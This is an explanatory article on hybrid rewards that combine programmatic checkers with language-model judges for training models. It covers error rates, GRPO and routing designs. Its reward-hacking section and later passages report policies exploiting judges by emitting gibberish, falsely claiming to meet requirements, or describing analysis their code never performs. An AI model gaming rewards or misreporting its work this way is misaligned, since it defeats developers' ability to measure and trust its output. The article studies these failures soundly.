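# Hybrid rewards that combine programmatic checks with model judgment

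## What is a semi-verifiable task, and what is a hybrid reward?

A hybrid reward is a single score for an AI model's answer that combines the result of a program with the judgment of another model. The program, or checker, tests what can be tested mechanically, such as whether code runs or a number matches a reference. The judge, usually a large language model, scores the rest, such as the soundness of the reasoning. Developers use hybrid rewards to evaluate and train language models, mainly on scientific and analytical work in which a correct number is only part of a good answer. The literature often calls both components "verifiers", which is unfortunate because anyone can read a checker's code to see why an answer failed, but nobody can inspect a judge model in the same way.

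### Between a sum and a poem

Tasks differ in how much of an answer a program can check. A program can fully grade an answer to 17 × 24 by comparing it with 408. It can count the syllables in a poem, but it cannot determine whether the poem is good. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the usual distinction between verifiable tasks, where a definitive ground truth allows an objective measure of correctness, and non-verifiable tasks, where the criteria are subjective. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) further divides verifiable problems into those that simple rules can grade and those where even establishing that two answers are equivalent takes reasoning.

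In a semi-verifiable task, a program can check some of the properties that matter in an answer, but not all of them. Most data analysis is semi-verifiable. The term is not used consistently. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rewards in which a judge scores answers against written criteria and no program is involved. When the Chinese lab Moonshot announced its model Kimi K2, it described writing a research report as usually non-verifiable, although a program could check at least some of the numbers in one.

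*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how wide this middle ground is. The study gathered 317 million human preference judgments on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including software, mathematics, peer review and humor. It predicted the judgments with programs alone, with programs plus written criteria, and with a model trained directly on the texts. Adding written criteria improved the predictions in every field, and the trained model improved them further. Even in mathematics, programs and written criteria together missed 8 to 26% of the preference, depending on the task, and the shortfall was largest in peer review and creative writing. The judgments record what people chose (which answer won votes, which patch the maintainers merged), not whether the work was correct. The results therefore show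 how much of human preference programs fail to capture, rather than how many errors they miss.

### A file of count rates

Suppose a model receives a file of count rates from a radioactive sample. It must return the code of its analysis, the sample's half-life (the time in which the activity falls by half) and a short interpretation. Say the reference half-life is 10 minutes. The detector also registers a constant background, which it would register with no sample present, so the measured rate is

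R(t) = R₀ · 2^(−t/10) + background.

The checker runs the code and compares the reported half-life with the reference. It returns 1 if the code runs and the half-life is within 2% of the reference (9.8 to 10.2 minutes), and 0 otherwise. Real checkers work similarly. For statistical analyses, the checker in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) extracts test statistics, p-values and effect sizes from the output and compares them with reference values, allowing a tolerance of 0.01.

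The 2% test does not check how the model treated the background, whether it stated an uncertainty, or whether its conclusion goes beyond the data. The judge scores those properties using a rubric, a list of requirements for this one task. Each requirement is called a criterion and often has a weight. Plesner and colleagues give the common scoring rule, which is to add up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divide by the sum of all positive weights. Criteria with negative weights describe faults and lower the total. Suppose the rubric here gives 4 points for subtracting the background, 3 for an uncertainty on the half-life, 2 for a conclusion that stays within the data and 1 for explaining where the uncertainty comes from. Four invented answers would then score as follows.

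| Answer | Reported half-life | Checker | Criteria met | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 min | 1 | background | 0.4 |
| B | 9.9 min | 1 | background, uncertainty, source of uncertainty | 0.8 |
| C | 14.4 min | 0 | background, uncertainty, restrained conclusion | 0.9 |
| D | 11.6 min | 0 | restrained conclusion | 0.2 |

Answer C is careful except that it gives the mean lifetime, which is the half-life divided by ln 2, as the half-life. Answer D doesn't subtract the background radiation. If the sample starts at 1,000 counts per minute and the background is 50, the reading falls from 1,050 to 175 in half an hour. The reading therefore falls by a factor of six, although the sample's own count falls by a factor of eight, and the calculated half-life is 30 / log₂ 6, or 11.6 minutes.

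The checker separates A and B from C and D but doesn't rank the answers within either pair. The judge ranks the answers C, B, A, D, from best to worst. A hybrid reward combines the checker's score c and the judge's score j into one number, r = f(c, j). Among other things, the choice of f determines whether C, which is careful but wrong, scores above A, which is right but careless.

### What a passed check establishes

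For the multiplication, matching 408 simply is correctness. Many checks establish less than that, because they test a condition that every correct answer meets and some incorrect answers meet too. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this situation one-sided verifiability and describe it with two probabilities:

- q_neg = P(answer is wrong | check rejects it)
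- q_pos = P(answer is wrong | check accepts it)

A check is one-sided when q_neg is close to 1 but q_pos is well above 0. Unit tests for code are the standard example. A failed test exposes a bug, but code that passes every test may still have bugs the tests missed. On three coding benchmarks, between 20% and 67% of the solutions that passed the public tests were wrong.

The half-life check verifies the number but not the analysis behind it. A model could recognize the isotope and recall its published half-life without fitting the data, or it could make two mistakes that cancel out. A score of 1 therefore means only that the check hasn't ruled out the analysis as a whole. Giving credit to something wrong is called a false positive. The opposite error, a false negative, is when the checker rejects something right, as when an answer of 600 seconds fails because the program expects minutes.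 *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* warns about confusing reasoning failures with formatting errors in this way.

### Learning from the score

In reinforcement learning, the model under training, called the policy, writes several answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. A reward function scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted model then writes the next batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes using this loop to train a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question.

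A raw score does not show whether an answer was good *for that prompt*. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, obtains the comparison from the group itself. For n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ,

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage reinforces a rollout and a negative one suppresses it, while a clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO needs no such network, and, as Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out, the group mean adjusts for difficulty automatically, since every rollout in the group faced the same question.

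If the checker alone determines the rewards for the four half-life answers, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A and B each receive an advantage of +1, although B's analysis is better, and C and D each receive −1. When a reward covers a whole answer, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so C's sound treatment of the background becomes less likely along with its wrong number.

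Now suppose all four answers had passed. Every reward would be 1, so every difference from the mean would be zero and the update would change nothing. The same happens whenever all the answers in a group get the same reward, including when they all fail, however good or bad they are. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations have to avoid dividing by it. Such ties are common in practice. Verma describes a run on competition mathematics in which 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. The run looked so broken that Verma prepared to stop it, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. A judge that returns graded scores makes ties rarer, which is one practical reason to add it to a pass-or-fail check.

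Nathan Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges advantages in groups that are nearly unanimous. If one rollout in sixteen is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, compared with +1 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. This is a problem for hybrid rewards when the judge's scores are nearly equal. If four answers all pass the checker and the judge scores them 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, their advantages are again −1 and +1, as large as those that separated right half-lives from wrong ones. Noise of 0.01 in the judge's scores then determines which answers the update reinforces.

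### Reward hacking

Training raises a reward that only stands in for the quality developers want. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises while that quality stagnates or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure under strong pressure to optimize it. Definitions vary in strictness. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows a 2022 formalization by Skalse and colleagues, which requires the true objective to get worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) includes exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests and manipulating the environment in which code runs, as well as the milder case in which a policy under-invests in qualities that nobody measures.

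The half-life task allows several of these. A policy could earn the checker's point by recalling the isotope's half-life, or raise the judge's score by confidently describing a background subtraction that its code never performs. Neither requires an intention to cheat. If a few rollouts happen to include such a description and score higher for it, GRPO makes it more common.

DeepSeek-AI reported that when it trained R1 with a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. It therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. Writing out the criteria in a rubric does not remove the problem, because an answer can satisfy every criterion and still fail at the underlying task (*ImpossibleRubrics*, 2026).

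### From answer matching to rubrics

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which replaced the learned reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* reported that R1-Zero, trained only with rule-based rewards for correctness and format, improved its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. The later R1 model was trained with rules to judge the substance of mathematics answers and a reward model to judge that of general answers, but the two were never combined to judge the substance of a single answer.

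Answer matching doesn't work for tasks that have no answer to match, so during 2025 developers turned to rubrics for those tasks. Rubrics were already used for evaluation, for instance in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used them as training rewards and treated a program's check as a rubric with a single criterion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on verifiable rewards together with the model's own rubric-based critiques. The change is hard to credit to any one paper. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes a slow transition in which the instructions given to judges became steadily more detailed.

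Commercial tools have also supported the combination. OpenAI's fine-tuning service offers string checks, Python programs and model-based graders, though the company is now deprecating these graders. Grades range from 0 to 1, which allows partial credit, and a "multigrader" combines them into a single score using a formula that the developer supplies.

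## Why not use the checker alone or the judge alone?

Checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Recall is the share of correct answers that a component accepts, so a checker with 70% recall rejects 30 of every 100 correct answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. A checker that accepts one correct answer and rejects all the others has perfect precision but almost no recall.

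### 750 answers to awkward problems

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers with model judgment on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses. The study used these responses to test three checkers, a judge that compares each response with the reference answer, and a reward model that gives each response a numerical score without using a reference. A reward-model score above a chosen threshold counts as an acceptance, so that the reward model can be compared with the others. The false-positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that each component accepted.

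| Component | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker: math_reward | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Checker: Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Checker: math_verify, as packaged in the training library verl | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with reference answer | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
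| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |

These rates imply that 386 of the responses were correct and 364 were wrong. The strictest checker therefore accepted 39 correct answers and one wrong one, while the best checker accepted 264 correct answers and no wrong ones. The reward model at its loosest threshold accepted 354 correct answers, but also 169 wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 still left it accepting 66 wrong answers, and it then accepted fewer correct ones than the best checker.

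Half the problems were chosen because checkers tend to reject correct answers to them, and the reward model had to work without the answer key, so the test was hard for both. The best checker had no false positives in 364 answers, but *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a measured false-positive rate of zero holds only for the cases tested. Even for similar answers, the true rate could be nearly 1%.

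The gap is smaller on more ordinary problems, but in the same direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that three popular checkers had over 99% precision on common mathematics training sets but an average recall of only 86%. On a general science dataset, the recall of one of them fell to 47%. Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger, because strong models solve problems with complicated answers that the rules don't cover. A checker that is adequate at the start of a project can therefore become less reliable as the model improves.

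### Why checkers reject correct answers

An answer matcher extracts the final answer, standardizes its format and compares it with the reference. It accepts the answer only if its rules can show that the two are equal, so it rejects any answer written in notation the programmer did not anticipate.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured which notations cause checkers to make mistakes. The audit rewrote reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake and no human had to judge it. Other rewrites changed the meaning, to test for false positives. In all, Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. The share of equivalent answers they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the four were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of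 the equivalent answers. Differences in configuration may also explain why two versions of this library scored so differently in the table above.

Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. For the library's default configuration, 93.0% came from whitespace and punctuation. For example, it accepted ½ but rejected ½ followed by a period. Models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions as the audit, so the audit shows where a checker is weak but not how often it will fail in use.

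Ordering is harder to fix. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, the reference answer listed the integers from 10 to 14 and then those from −2 to 2. The Math-Verify library rejected a response that gave the same two runs in the opposite order. Ignoring order would not work, because the program would accept the point (3, 6) in place of (6, 3). The checker has to distinguish sets from coordinate pairs.

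Units raise a similar problem, as with the half-life given in seconds instead of minutes. In Xin's audit, checkers accepted between 50 and 100% of answers that ended with a unit. Xin does not count this as a defect, since some checkers were never advertised as handling units. Software can do much better. The checker in *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses a units library that treats joules and kg·m²/s² as interchangeable. But torque has the same dimensions as energy, so an answer can pass a units check and still describe the wrong quantity.

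Sometimes a checker returns no verdict. One of Xin's four checkers, which compares the text, then the numbers, then the algebra, crashed on or failed to parse 12.7% of the equivalent answers but accepted all the others. Another, which cleans up the text and compares it, always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected 4.8%. If the training code turns a crash into a reward of 0, the first checker looks worse at recognizing equivalent answers, when its actual problem is parsing. Scoring crashes this way also makes a checker that crashes on wrong answers look better than it is, because each crash looks like a correct rejection. The scientific benchmark *SciIF* (2026) avoids this problem by sending an answer to a judge whenever a rule can't run reliably.

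The checker that made no mistakes on equivalent answers had a different flaw. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which makes sense for a measured half-life but not for a count. Since 1 is 0.01% of 10,000, the checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was a whole number of 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

### Why judges accept wrong answers

A model judge can recognize that 600 seconds is 10 minutes without a rule for the conversion. But because no rule constrains it, it can also accept an answer without first establishing that it equals the correct one. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 credited a response that gave only some of the required solutions.

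Judges also make mistakes in arithmetic. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 63,000 cases where several judges' verdicts conflicted, and calculation errors were the largest category. They then trained a small judge to call a Python interpreter and a unit converter. This judge reached 91.9% accuracy on a difficult verification benchmark, compared with 88.7% for o3, a much more general model without those tools. Judges' accuracy also varies by scientific subject. On a deliberately difficult test in *SCI-Verifier*, by Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), every judge did worst in physics. GPT-5 scored 74.6% in physics and 89.0% in biology.

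Checkers and judges tend to err in opposite directions, but there are many exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a component tests and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. Unit tests are programs, but they mostly err by accepting wrong solutions. In one study, however, 61.9% of the tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. The reward model that accepted so many wrong answers in Tao and colleagues' comparison accepted only 2.0% of them in another study and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that study were artificial corruptions, which are probably easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

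Judges can also misread a technical failure. In *HALLMARK* (2026), language models that looked up citations in several databases flagged 43 to 48% of genuine references as fake, compared with 5% for a cautious rule-based program. The models tended to flag a reference if any one database returned no match, even when the others listed it.

### Which errors cost more

Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The gap between them is

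J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so this gap is what distinguishes good rollouts from bad ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors multiply the learning signal by J, with a further adjustment for the standard deviation. By this measure, the strictest checker in Tao and colleagues' comparison (J = 0.10) is worse than the reward model at its loosest threshold (0.45), while the best checker (0.68) is better than both.

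The formula treats the two errors as equally harmful, which is reasonable only if they are random. A policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted systematic errors in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy learned to avoid that format, and training was only slower. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero.

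Huang and colleagues saw something similar with a real judge. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training iterations the policy was earning its reward by outputting single symbols and gibberish. A judge that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning resisted this exploitation in the same setting. False positives are therefore the more dangerous error if the policy can find them, and a judge's accuracy before training is weak evidence that the policy won't.

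### What a second component adds

One reason to combine a checker with a judge is that the judge can repair the checker's mistakes. Huang and colleagues sent only the answers the checker rejected to a small judge that they had not fine-tuned. The policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the checker alone, but training took 25.7% longer. On general science, where the checker had missed more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. *TinyV* (2025) uses the same arrangement, and Gupta and Joshi put its gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step. They also cite a judge that was far more accurate than the checker but improved training by only 0.8 points. Tao and colleagues report larger gains from combining a checker with a reward model, though a plain weighted sum of the two did much worse than their method.

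The other reason is that the checker can't assess some properties, such as the stated uncertainty in the half-life task, even if its recall and precision are perfect. This is the stronger argument for semi-verifiable tasks, but most of the evidence above doesn't test it, because mathematics studies usually use both the checker and the judge to assess whether the final answer is correct.

Adding a second component can introduce errors that outweigh the ones it fixes. The best checker in the table wrongly rejected 122 of the 386 correct answers. If the reward model, at its loosest threshold, could overrule the checker's rejections, it would let in 169 wrong answers, and J would fall from 0.68 to 0.54 even if it recovered all 122 correct ones. The judge with the reference answer would let in only 23 wrong answers, so it would raise J if it recovered at least 25 of the 122. Whether it would do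 so depends on how much the two components' mistakes overlap, which cannot be determined from their separate error rates. Requiring both components to accept an answer would let no wrong answers through, but recall could not rise above the checker's 68.4%.

Whether a judge helps also depends on the rule that uses its scores. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), one small judge's scores lowered accuracy by 10 points under one rule and raised it by 6.7 points under another, compared with taking the most common answer. That result comes from one judge and two benchmarks, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding a judge can only help.

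When the judge scores something the checker doesn't test, there is no independent result to check its score against. The rubric can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi distinguish a judge's wrong verdicts from badly chosen criteria, and a better judge corrects only the verdicts.

### When one component is enough

A checker is enough when only the final answer matters and the program recognizes nearly every correct form of it. Huang and colleagues recommend rules alone in that case. Competition problems with numerical answers come close to meeting these conditions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* found that a strong judge mattered much more for complicated answers than on DeepScaleR, a dataset with many numerical ones. But Huang and colleagues got their 2.3-point gain on that same dataset, so using a checker alone may still give up some performance there. It makes sense to repair the checker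 first, because stripping a trailing period or asking for the half-life in minutes takes little work and doesn't add a judge that the policy could fool.

A judge alone is enough when no program can test anything important, or when the available test measures the wrong thing, but the judge then has to be accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the judge to search for a specific error instead of certifying the whole answer, because finding one error is easier. Their judge could still reject valid work, and unlike a deterministic check, it offers no structural protection against doing so.

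## How is an answer divided between checker and judge?

Some systems send each prompt to either the checker or the judge. Others call the judge only when the checker can't confirm an answer, and a few assign each criterion for an answer to one or the other. Only this last approach lets the checker and the judge score different properties of the same answer, which semi-verifiable tasks need.

### Routing by task

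Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained models that answer questions about images. Their method, HARMO, computes the accuracy reward as

- R = R_rule if the answer is verifiable
- R = R_RM if the answer is open-ended

where R_rule comes from a program and R_RM from a learned reward model, which acts as the judge. The kind of answer a question calls for determines the route, so developers can fix it before training starts. Of the 21,192 training questions, 16,192 asked for a number, an equation or an option letter and went to the program. The other 5,000 were open-ended and went to a reward model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-AI divided R1's training prompts in much the same way.

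With this design, GRPO never has to compare a checker's score with a judge's, because all rollouts in a group answer the same prompt.

Training with HARMO gave higher accuracy than training with the reward model alone: 67.4% against 63.7% on MathVista and 25.9% against 22.3% on MATH-Vision, but only 41.9% against 41.0% on MathVerse. These HARMO scores are identical to those of a run that also rewarded correct formatting. Without the format reward, the hybrid scored 40.4% on MathVerse, slightly below the reward model alone, but kept most of its lead on the other two benchmarks. Most of the hybrid's gain over the untrained model probably came from the program. When Gulhane and Indurthi replaced the hybrid's reward model with a tiny model that only measured similarity to a reference answer, the average gain in mathematics was 11.7%, compared with 7.9% for the reward model alone.

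The half-life task fits this design badly. It requires a number, so it would go to the program, and nothing would score the treatment of the background or the interpretation. If the task went to the reward model instead, answer C's wrong half-life would lower its reward only if the model detected the mistake. Routing by task works for a mix of fully checkable and fully open prompts, but it doesn't split a single answer between the program and the reward model.

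### Judging only what the checker can't confirm

The Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team (2026), in *SearchArt*, trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Its reward for the final answer follows a rule-first, judge-fallback procedure:

1. A program compares the answer with the reference, using exact matching, numerical consistency or equality of sets.
2. If the program confirms a match, the reward is 1 and the judge never runs.
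3. Otherwise the program returns "inconclusive", and a language model reads the question, the answer and the reference and returns a score between 0 and 1.

The judge serves as a fallback for correct answers that the rules miss, such as paraphrases, alternative names for the same person or place, and answers in another language. But the program never returns 0, so the judge also scores every wrong answer that the program doesn't mistakenly accept, and its score alone determines whether those answers earn a reward.

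The judge that Huang and colleagues added to their mathematics checker worked the same way. On a fixed set of answers, the combination raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. That precision mostly reflects the easy answers the checker had already accepted. In their main training dataset, the small judge recognized only half of the correct answers that the checker had not accepted, and only 70% of the answers the judge accepted were correct.

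The policy that learned to submit single symbols and gibberish was also trained with the judge as a fallback for the checker. The checker had no rule that matched a lone bracket to a reference answer, so it passed the bracket to the judge, which accepted it. A checker that can accept answers but not reject them gives no protection against a judge's false positives.

A program can decide more answers if it is also allowed to reject them. If an answer and its reference both parse as numbers in the same unit and differ by more than the tolerance, the program can return 0. It would then reject a half-life of 14.4 minutes and send "600 seconds" to the judge. But a parsing error would be final. If the answer mentions both the mean lifetime and the half-life, a program that picks out the wrong number rejects a correct analysis without sending it to the judge.

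A fallback also puts scores from the checker and the judge into the same GRPO group. Suppose the checker gives 1 to a correct answer in the expected wording, and the judge gives 0.9 to a correct paraphrase. The update then favors the expected wording. *SearchArt* discards groups in which every answer is correct, where this difference would matter most, but the difference remains in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. A judge that returns only 0 or 1 would avoid the problem.

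The same arrangement is common in evaluation. In *Beyond Scalars* (2026), a language model judged the answers that a parser couldn't match, and a manual audit of 100 of its verdicts found over 95% agreement. That is reassuring for a benchmark, but it doesn't show how accurate the judge would be in training, where the policy adapts to it.

In the half-life task, a fallback would still not score the uncertainty or the conclusion, because the checker and the judge both test only whether the reported number is right.

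### Routing by criterion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, assign each criterion separately to a program or a model judge. Their method, RLR3, trains models on questions about images, where a program can often check the final answer but not every observation or reasoning step behind it. Several large models draft a rubric for each question, and a further step merges the drafts, keeping the items most of them agree on. The rubric gives every criterion a weight and a reference. For criteria a program can settle, it also names one of six checking functions, which compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and boxes or points in an image. In the data used to train the scoring model, programs handled 61% of the criteria.

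Scoring a checkable criterion takes two steps. First, a language model called the extractor reads the question, the answer, the criterion and the name of the checking function. It copies out the value the answer gives, or returns an empty value if the answer gives none. Then a program compares this value with the target, which the extractor never sees.

For the remaining criteria, the same language model acts as the judge. In this role it does see a written reference, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It doesn't see the image in either role. RLR3 then adds up the weighted scores, but withholds the whole reward if an essential criterion fails.

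In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a program and a judge score the same answer differently. The question asks which component in a diagram of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the target is "Boiler". A deliberately evasive answer describes a "main heat exchange vessel" without naming the component. The extractor finds no name, so the program gives 0. A judge that compares the answer with the reference gives full credit, even though its explanation notes that the answer never uses the word "boiler".

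This strictness can cause false negatives on individual criteria, like those that affect ordinary answer matchers. The text function measures string similarity, so "steam generator" would also score badly unless the rubric listed it as an acceptable alternative.

### Checking a value instead of a verdict

A rubric writer could make almost any criterion look checkable. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to state correctly that a man is wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. The extractor could read the answer and output "true", which the program would then compare with the expected value, "true". The comparison would be deterministic, but it would add nothing to the judgment the extractor had already made.

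RLR3 lets a program check a value that the extractor has taken from the answer, but not a conclusion that the extractor has reached about it. In the half-life example, the extractor may return "10.1" but not "background subtracted: yes". The instructions for writing rubrics forbid turning a judgment into a true-or-false target, and they offer only the checking functions that suit the type of task.

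The boundary is less clear for units. RLR3's function for mathematical expressions compares values without their units, and the unit is given only in the wording of the criterion. If the criterion asks for minutes and the answer says 600 seconds, the extractor can copy 600, which the program will reject, or convert it to 10, a calculation the program doesn't check. The extractor also has to decide which number is the final one when an answer contains several.

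The language model also has to follow the routes the rubric sets. Before training, Yu and colleagues' scoring model chose the right route and function for only 82% of criteria. Training raised this to 100%, and the model then scored 95.0% of criteria correctly. But it scored every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of answers.

### An audit of 2,000 answers

Yu and colleagues audited the scoring model on 1,000 normal answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The bad answers included 250 of each of four kinds: answers that discussed the problem without making a final choice, irrelevant answers, plausible wrong answers, and adversarial answers designed to win undeserved credit. The audit compared RLR3 with versions that showed the model the image, showed it the targets, or removed the program and let the model score everything. In the table below, accuracy is for normal answers, and the other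 columns give false-positive rates.

| Version | Accuracy | No final choice | Irrelevant | Plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image shown | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Targets shown | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The four versions give nearly the same results on normal answers, where removing the program even seems to help slightly. Clear differences appear only on the bad answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model given the image solves the problem itself and credits the answer with its own solution, and that a model given the target copies the target.

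Showing the targets raised false positives about as much as removing the program did, even though the program still made the comparison. So the protection against false positives seems to come mainly from hiding the targets, and less from the comparison being exact. The targets can be hidden only because a program makes the comparison.

A programmatic check is still vulnerable to errors by the model that extracts its input. On adversarial answers, RLR3's false-positive rate was 21.4% for criteria that a program checked and 13.7% for those the judge scored. The extractor must have supplied matching values that the answers hadn't properly given. These attacks came from a search for weaknesses in this kind of scoring model, so an ordinary policy would probably have lower rates at first, but training also searches for weaknesses and could raise them.

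The audit's evidence is only suggestive. With 250 answers of each kind and about three criteria per answer, the gap between 11.5% and 15.1% amounts to fewer than 30 criteria. The labels also came from models. Several large models scored the normal answers. Language models wrote and labeled the constructed ones, and two more models checked the results. If these models make the same mistakes as the scoring model, the audit would miss them.

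### Does it train a better model?

Yu and colleagues trained the same vision-language model on three datasets, with either RLR3 or a checker alone. They averaged its scores over 15 visual benchmarks. Before training, the average was 73.5.

| Training data | Checker only | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent across datasets but vary by benchmark. The We-Math score rose from 67.3 to 74.3 with OpenMMR, while the DynaMath score fell from 80.0 to 76.4 with DeepVision. For each run, the table uses the saved version of the model that did best on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of both methods.

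These results support using rubrics more than they support routing. RLR3 was compared with a checker that scored only the final answer, not with a judge that scored every criterion, so the gains could come from the additional criteria, how they were routed, or how RLR3 combined the scores. Because the benchmarks mostly grade final answers, the results suggest that rewarding intermediate observations helped the model reach correct answers, but don't show whether its explanations improved. Every task involved an image, so the results may not carry over to long analyses with code.

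### When the judge writes the program

RLR3 assigns each criterion to the checker or the judge when it writes the rubric. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the judge makes this assignment while scoring. It reads the rubric and one answer, decides which criteria are mechanical, and writes a Python program to test them. It scores the other criteria by reading the answer.

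In one case, the instructions required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer had 16 p's and the other had 13. The judge counted them with a program and preferred the right answer in all six runs. A competing judge used almost the same criterion but only read the answers, and it preferred the wrong one every time.

In this design, the program reads the answer directly, so no extractor can supply a missing value. But the judge writes a new program each time, and a bug in it can produce a wrong verdict that looks objective. The program can also check only what it can compute from the answer itself, such as word counts, formats and arithmetic. It has no hidden target to compare against, so it could confirm that 30 / log₂ 6 is 11.6 but not that the half-life is 10 minutes.

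Liu and Wang also trained policies against both judges. With the reading-only judge, strict accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, and 56 of the 541 responses explicitly claimed to have met the requirements, up from one before training. With the judge that ran programs, accuracy rose to 76.0%, and no more than two responses made such a claim. Running programs may not fully explain the difference, because a policy trained against another reading-only judge also improved in accuracy and made only one such claim.

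### What the scoring model should see

RLR3 withholds information from the model that scores the answers, whereas Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, withhold it from the policy. They turned roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy sees only the question. The judge scores the whole answer without any programmatic checks, using the question, the rubric and the passage.

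The two designs hide different information because their models do different jobs. An extractor reports what an answer says, so it doesn't need the correct value. A judge that scores a scientific explanation has to decide whether the explanation's claims are true, and without the passage it would have to rely on what it learned in training. RLR3 likewise gives its judge a written reference and hides targets from its extractor.

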